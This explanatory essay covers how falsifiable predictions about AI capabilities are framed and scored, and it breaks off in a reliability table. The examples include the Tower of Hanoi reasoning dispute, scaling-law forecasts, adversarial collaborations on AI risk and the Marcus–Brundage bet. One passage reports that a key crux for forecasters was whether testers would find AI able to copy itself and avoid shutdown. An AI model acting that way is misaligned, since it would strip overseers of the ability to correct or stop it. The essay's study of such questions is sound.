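# Falsifiable predictions about AI capabilities: why researchers make them, how they are scored, and why many critics avoid them

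## What makes a claim about the limits of AI testable?

A claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) can or cannot do is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Many claims in the public debate over AI do not meet this standard. One example is "language models cannot reason". (Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next.) If a model solves a logic puzzle, the person who made the claim can reply that it matched a pattern from its training text, and if the model fails, the same person can count the failure as support. No result can count against the claim because nobody has specified what reasoning by a machine would look like.

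The following claim is testable: "Before the end of 2030, no language model will write out a correct solution to the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi in a single response, without running any code." The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. The claim specifies a task, the conditions and a date, and a short program can check any list of moves that a model produces. It also includes a *failure threshold*, a result that the person making the claim agrees in advance would prove it wrong.

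A narrow, testable claim is much less interesting than "language models cannot reason", and someone who believes the broad claim might not care much if the narrow one proved false.

### Popper and falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea partly to a contrast between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory implied that light would bend near a massive body, which seemed very improbable to physicists of the day, and the measurements of 1919 could have contradicted it. Freud's theory, as Popper read it, could explain any human behaviour. Popper considered this a weakness and concluded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", meaning that researchers must agree in advance which observations would refute the theory.

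Popper may have been unfair to Freud. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that in 1895 Freud had said phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his account of anxiety neurosis, which gave the account a failure threshold. Grünbaum concluded that the theory was testable but that the clinical evidence for it was poor.

Popper accepted that unfalsifiable ideas could still be enlightening and help people towards a better understanding. Someone who holds that language models cannot reason may well have noticed something true, but has not yet made a claim that a test result could count against.

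### One success against many failures

Popper saw laws of nature as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", so one working machine would refute it. A *limit claim* about AI has the same form, because it is a claim that AI systems of some kind cannot do a given task, either by a given date or ever. A *capability claim* is a claim that some AI system can do a given task under given conditions.

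A single demonstration that an AI system can do a task refutes the claim that none can. A failure does not prove the claim, because it shows only that one system, with one set of instructions, did not do the task on one occasion. Another prompt or a later model might succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else.

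A thousand failures cannot confirm "no AI system will ever do this", because "ever" includes systems that nobody has built yet. Only a mathematical proof that the task is impossible could rule out one of those systems succeeding. The failures may still make the claim a sensible bet, particularly if the testers tried hard to get a success.

An open-ended capability claim has the opposite problem. No failure can disprove "AI will do this one day", because AI might still do it later. Adding a deadline, such as "by the end of 2030", makes the claim false if AI hasn't done it by then. A deadline also helps sceptics, because their prediction that AI won't do it in time can turn out to be right.

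| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI system will do X one day | No observation | One success |
| Some AI system will do X by the end of 2030 | 2030 ends without a success | One success by then |
| No AI system will ever do X | One success | No observation |
| No AI system will do X by the end of 2030 | One success by then | 2030 ends without a success |

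The two dated claims are exact opposites, so an optimist and a sceptic can each commit to one. But if 2030 ends without a known success, it may be that nobody tried or that a company succeeded without announcing it. A claim about whether there will be a public demonstration avoids most of this problem.

The word "can" also leaves the success rate unstated. A model that solves a puzzle once in fifty attempts can solve it in one sense, but not reliably enough for most practical purposes. A single success refutes the claim that no model will ever solve the puzzle, but not the claim that no model solves it nine times in ten.

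### What to blame when a test fails

Test results are often hard to interpret. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing around 1900, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis and many other assumptions, including ones about their instruments and surroundings. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

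The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates underdetermination with two planets. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so they supposed that another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on it. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly had no good explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

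In AI, the extra assumptions concern *elicitation*, which means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. They also concern the *harness*, the software that gives the model tasks and tools and collects its answers, and whether those answers are scored correctly. A dispute that began in 2025 over the Tower of Hanoi depended on almost all of these assumptions.

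In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. They made the puzzles larger step by step and took 25 samples from each model at each size. The main models could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Past a certain size, which differed between models, accuracy dropped to almost nothing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

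Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test rather than the models and raised two main objections, one much stronger than the other. Lawsen is right about the stronger one, which concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom. Shojaee and colleagues had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Mathematicians have shown that those cases have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them.

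The other objection was that the token limit left the models too little room for their answers. Lawsen asked several models for a small program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, and they did very well, though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for solid statistics. But the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves would take about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and attributes it to the models cutting their answers short unnecessarily.

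Popper came to accept that scientists may adjust their background assumptions after a failed prediction, and objected only when the sole purpose was to save the theory. Lawsen's explanation meets this standard because it leads to a new test. If long answers are the obstacle, a model should do better when it gives its moves in short instalments. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. A setup in which two models worked out the moves in dialogue did worse, with trouble from four disks on. In River Crossing, when the test was limited to solvable cases, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four. The paper used a different model from those in the Apple study, so it is not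 quite a rerun, but its results suggest that the test itself caused much of the River Crossing result and that the models' limits caused at least part of the Tower of Hanoi result.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) then used a different harness, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to complete all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move. It collects repeated answers and accepts a move once it leads every rival by a set number of votes.

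Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent. Its chance of finishing ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Its chance of finishing twenty disks is practically zero. Now let the system vote. If the correct move has probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, Meyerson and colleagues give the chance that it wins by a lead of k votes as

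1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million votes, so a run of a million moves is very likely to contain no errors. Fairly small models were enough for this, without the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. However, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step.

MAKER refutes the claim that no system built from language models can solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, but it doesn't refute the claim that no language model will do so in a single response. People who say "AI can't do this" rarely specify which claim they mean.

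### Performance and competence

Both sides in that dispute inferred *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it did on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains it with two students, one who does well on a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. A model whose training data included the test questions is like the first student, and a model given a badly chosen prompt is like the second. According to the paper, researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for cases where a model succeeds without competence.

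A model can fail a test of an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may still show that ability. Human subjects also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't. A single wrong answer might also come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the reply. For reasons like these, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern over many similar items.

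Researchers usually look for such patterns with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. But a benchmark score still measures performance. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes strong models that handled ordering problems reasonably well up to a certain complexity but failed the paper's standard for the whole family of problems. A model can raise its score by succeeding over a wider range of complexity without mastering the general problem.

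The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse. If optimists blame every failure on poor elicitation and sceptics deny that any success shows competence, neither position can be falsified.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model failed a task because of a poor prompt or because it lacks the ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports an experiment with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid, then compared its predictions with the model's own stated judgements. The probe's mean accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the stated judgements, so the models held some information that did not reach their answers. The probe also did worse on one group of tasks, and the paper suggests that the models may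 largely lack the ability to do those tasks, in which case a better prompt is unlikely to help. The probe results are suggestive evidence at best, since a probe may pick up information that the model cannot use.

What an AI system can do also depends on whether its tools count as part of the system. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula from data, one term at a time. The data and the earlier terms contained everything a model needed to find the next term. Without tools, the models got worse as the number of earlier terms grew, until their accuracy collapsed, and the smaller models collapsed sooner. When the models could write and run code, Koplow and colleagues did not see the same collapse, even in small models. A testable claim about the limits of AI on this task therefore has to state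 whether the model may run code.

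## Why do researchers commit to predictions in advance?

A claim can have a clear failure threshold and still first be checked after the result is known. Predicting the result in advance is riskier because the researcher may be publicly wrong. Researchers take that risk for several reasons, the simplest of which involves memory.

### Hindsight and selective memory

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had.

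Selective memory makes this worse. Someone who has made twenty loose remarks about the future of AI can quote the three that came true, whereas a dated list would also show the other seventeen. "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing humans. Because the scenario included dates, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, could later estimate that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as predicted.

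### Theories that fit the same past

Two theories can explain everything that has happened so far and still disagree about what comes next. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied *research programmes*, families of theories that scientists revise over many years while keeping a common core. Like Popper, Lakatos accepted that scientists could revise their background assumptions after a failed prediction, but he wanted the revisions to lead to *novel predictions*, about things people would have had no reason to expect without the theory. He called a programme progressive if some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain facts that are already known. One of his examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758. Halley died in 1742, and a German amateur astronomer spotted the comet on Christmas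 Day 1758.

By Lakatos's standard, one theory of how language models solve puzzles is better than another if it predicts new results that the other does not.

Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of science, cares less about when a prediction was made than about how severely it was tested. She holds that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Suppose a researcher tries fifty formulas on ten years of benchmark scores and publishes the one that fits best. The good fit is very weak evidence, because at least one of the fifty would probably fit well by luck. Next year's scores are a more severe test, since the researcher can't choose a formula to suit them. Old data can also provide a severe test if they played no part in building the theory.

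For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper. It then compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Accurate predictions of left-out data are better evidence than a good fit alone, but the researchers could already see the whole history when they chose which curves to compare. A forecast of next year's scores would not have had that weakness.

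### Yudkowsky's question to a panel

People can argue about AI for years without naming a result they would predict differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, described an attempt to avoid this in a 2017 essay.

Yudkowsky was in the audience at a conference where well-known AI researchers were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work humans can. Most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, and two members kept quiet. Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

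Yudkowsky says that, after a silence, two panellists replied, much more tentatively than the panel had spoken about AGI. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense. The best recent score was between 50 and 60%, and within months it unexpectedly rose to about 70%.

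Yudkowsky inferred that the panellists had been talking about AGI without any model of future progress, and had started to build one only when they heard the question. He argued that anyone who knows what AI won't be able to do in ten years should find it much easier to say what it won't be able to do in two, and should have examples ready.

The inference is too strong, because a hard question ought to make people stop and think, and this one is harder than it looks. A panellist has to decide whether "very confident" means 90% or 99% and whom the feat should impress, then search a huge number of feats for the easiest one that is still out of reach. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was also present, and Yudkowsky remarks that DeepMind would have done any feat that was too easy. Panellists had very little to gain from naming a good feat and would look foolish if they named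 the wrong one.

People can also have a long-range view without a short-range one. Climate scientists can predict a warmer century without knowing whether it will rain next month. Someone might likewise think that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, and have no opinion about which tasks AI will master in the meantime. That position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it should say that it can't be tested in the next two years.

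The story is weak evidence because it comes only from Yudkowsky, who was using it to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign of AGI before they work on its dangers. His essay does not name the panellists who replied. There is also no comparison with people who thought AGI was close, who might have been just as quiet if asked for the most impressive feat that they were very confident AI *would* achieve in two years. If the account is accurate, it shows that experts can sound sure about the coming decades without having worked out what to expect in the next two years. It can't show how common this is, or that these experts were wrong about the coming decades.

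A survey that Yudkowsky also cites is better evidence that long-range forecasts were unreliable at the time. Katja Grace and colleagues collected forecasts from 352 AI researchers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 44 years when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but after 121 years when it was about every occupation. The researchers who got the second version had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed their dates later. Still, a well-founded forecast should not shift by 77 years because of a question's wording and the questions before it.

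### Opponents who look for a test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together on a test that both accept. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

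For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for *cruxes*. These were questions, usually with an answer due by 2030, that would do most to change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. (An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction or an almost total collapse of civilisation.)

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
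| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' views barely moved closer together, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the questions whose answers would most change their views was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments for the danger, but would raise their estimates of it after a real demonstration. The worried group would be less worried if years passed without such a demonstration.

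The two sides agreed on something that would count as evidence, but they did not expect near-term evidence to resolve much of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. They suggest that if a single question could settle much of the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux because both groups already expected very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed more about what it would do and how soon.

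METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is a smaller exercise with the same institute. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about the automation of AI research, partly to find out where experts disagree most.

Three "AI 2027" authors had similar trouble when they compared forecasts with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps tried to find near-term events on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised that they couldn't. The two groups then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

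All of them thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so high benchmark scores would not refute either side. None of them would be very surprised, either, if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

They did agree that the "normal technology" view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. They defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best humans. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in a repeating cycle. But they think their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrives more gradually, which makes the threshold less sharp. The three "AI 2027" authors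 gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so this test could take many years to resolve.

According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said in an interview that his assessment would change significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on the July workshop, explains why decisive events are so hard to find. As in the Duhem–Quine problem, both camps make assumptions that let them explain away unexpected results. At the time, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Similarly, when AI automates another research task,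 someone who expects slow progress can reply that the task was unusually easy to specify and check.

The participants still agreed that some things would be worth measuring, including the length of tasks AI can complete, how well it handles vaguely specified work, and whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, that would suggest human researchers will continue to be needed.

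Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had similar difficulties. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

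### Predictions to plan by

AI companies need predictions because they can't keep repeating their largest training runs until the settings are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted some of the performance of GPT-4, then its most advanced model, from much smaller ones.

One prediction concerned *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and fitted the curve

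L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computing used in training and b is negative, so that loss falls as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing OpenAI used. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so it could not have predicted an ability that first appeared in GPT-4. OpenAI says it registered these predictions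 before training finished, but it published them together with the results, so outsiders cannot check that the predictions came first.

One trend reversed in a task called Hindsight Neglect, where a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from the odds alone, ignoring how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

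Later attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how loss relates to performance on particular tasks. They found that a linear law fit closely only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by skipping loss and predicting scores directly from computing. If Q is a model's accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, their formula is

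−log Q = A / Cᵅ,

where A and α are constants that they fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as much computing roughly halves −log Q. That takes a model from 50% to about 71%, and another tenfold increase takes it to about 84%. For twelve benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

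These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained all the models in a similar way, excluded scores close to random guessing when they fitted the formula, and extrapolated less than sevenfold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, likewise reports that loss tracks capability well as long as the training data stay the same. Studies cited in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also find that average scores over several tasks are easier to predict than many single-task scores.

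But a model's score depends on more than computing. Companies train their models further after the main run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can shift performance substantially without changing the computing used for the main run. Trends from one model to the next can also break. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's comparison of new models with a straight line through eight earlier results. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the line, but Claude Mythos Preview was well above it.

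Some companies also decide in advance how they will respond to a test result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name capabilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The frameworks also set out how test results will affect decisions about development and release. Deciding this early makes sense because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to dismiss a worrying result.

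Governments have to act on less precise forecasts. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks their argument into three claims, the first of which is a forecast that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. A government that waited to see whether this came true might have little time left to prepare.

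### Is prediction the only mark of good science?

The main objection to committing to predictions in advance is that good science doesn't have to predict. Darwin's theory of evolution explained the fossil record and the distribution of species, but no biologist could have used it to forecast which species would appear next. A prediction can also succeed without much understanding behind it. OpenAI's curve correctly predicted GPT-4's loss without explaining why loss follows such a curve or showing which abilities would accompany that loss. One scholar in the survey of adversarial collaborators went further, objecting that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!"

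Measurement can be useful even when nobody has made a forecast. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which a human had to fix. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single trial is easy to dismiss as unscientific, but it was enough for them to warn Apple that thousands of automated submissions might soon follow.

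Researchers who measure what current models do, or explain why those models fail, don't need to make forecasts. But someone who says that AI will never do a task, or won't do it within ten years, has already made a forecast, and specifying what result would prove it wrong only makes it possible to check.

Explanations also benefit from predictions, as Lawsen's account of the Tower of Hanoi failures did. For example, evolutionary theory implied that animals intermediate between fish and four-legged land animals had once existed, and other fossils suggested roughly when. Palaeontologists therefore searched rocks of the right age in Arctic Canada, and in 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and wrist-like bones in its fins.

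## What must a prediction state before anyone can test it?

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can perform at least eight of them by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

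Before anyone else can test a prediction about AI, it must specify which systems count, what the task is, what help the systems get, what score they must reach and how consistently, when the deadline is, and who decides the result. Few public claims about AI specify all of this. A probability or betting odds then show how confident the forecaster is.

Most of the ten tasks leave something important to the judges.

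| Task | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How many films, and how many slips |
| Answer questions about new novels "reliably", including things the text only implies | What success rate "reliably" means |
| Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations | What counts as good enough |
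| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | How persuasive, and how many briefs |
| "Reliably" build bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description | How to show that a program has no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Literary merit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Artistic merit |
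| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Scientific importance, which may take decades to become clear |
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which papers |

The mathematics task is the most clear-cut, because a program can verify the result. Invented legal cases are also easy to catch. The three tasks that mention Pulitzers, Oscars and Nobels depend on taste. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so if the judges rejected the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, he would lose even if AI did the other seven tasks perfectly.

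A reader who commented on the bet thought that those three tasks went well beyond general intelligence and that the terms favored Marcus. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they don't say what success on seven would show.

### Which systems count

Ten separate systems, each good at one task, would not win the bet for Brundage. The terms allow some tailoring, because people also watch films before they write a screenplay, but they don't allow a completely custom-built system. They set no maximum number of systems. One model with ten harnesses might count as one system or as ten, and the judges can decide how general it is.

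The bet is about what is technically feasible at modest cost, so AI does not fail a task merely because no company expected to profit from it. That is fair to Brundage, but it means the judges may have to estimate what somebody could have built, which is much harder than watching a demonstration.

Results for one model often don't hold for another. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of people and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a boat for two. A claim made in the summer of 2025 that "language models" could not solve the three-pair puzzle would have been wrong about a model already in use.

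### What the task is, and where its examples come from

The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature, so a single obscure failure might have counted against AI. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it in a footnote. AI must now convert the proofs in all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics into computer-checkable form. The proofs may rely only on results in existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that someone could reach from those libraries by reading at most N more pages.

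The footnote gives N as "TBA" and does not specify who picks the papers. The standard is also high. If the papers are equally hard and a system converts 95% of them on average, its chance of getting 20 out of 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would need a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance.

AI has already written formal mathematics on a far larger scale. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This does not complete the task in the bet, which starts from other people's published proofs, but it makes success by the end of 2027 look likely.

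Apple's puzzle study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, shows what can go wrong when researchers don't check their examples. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and argued that their finding survives because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. That is a fair reply for the models they tested, but it doesn't fix the assumption that the puzzle gets harder as the number of pairs grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, but little trouble with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A larger boat leaves many more ways to cross, so "River Crossing with five pairs" isn't a well-defined task until someone states the boat's size.

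Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt told the models to find the shortest solution, but the scoring program accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt would have attempted a much harder task than the scoring required.

A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), avoided impossible cases by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

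### Tools, attempts, budget and human help

Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. This is generous, since a million dollars would pay for a very large number of attempts at a screenplay, and they don't rule out submitting only the best. But someone has to choose the best, and the books, screenplays and discoveries must be produced with "little or no human involvement". Presumably people may spend the ten person-weeks preparing the system but not improving its drafts, though Marcus and Brundage don't specify where preparation ends.

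Brundage could cite the Riemann proof as a Nobel-calibre discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the models extensively over months. On that account, the proof fails the bet's condition about human involvement. Marcus also doubts that the proof is very useful or technically innovative, which would give the judges a separate reason to reject it. There would be less to argue about if the bet had included a measure of human help, such as hours of expert time.

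Shojaee and colleagues tested models without tools, whereas Lawsen had models write a program. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is reasonable, but it limits their conclusion to what models can do without tools.

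The revised paper also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move supports that cut-off. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 available, but thirteen would take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues add evidence that the token limit did not cause the failures in smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

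Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and this setting made some difference too. When Shojaee and colleagues switched off the randomness in one model, DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. A critic who had predicted total failure at eight disks would have been right or wrong depending on this setting.

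### What score, and how consistently

A model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to leave alone with a task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

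Suppose a model gets a question right c times out of six. Its ordinary score on that question is c/6. Kelly and colleagues also calculate the chance that four answers, drawn at random from the six, are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is 5/15, or 33%. To get the score for a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the chances for its four questions. This gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

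| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
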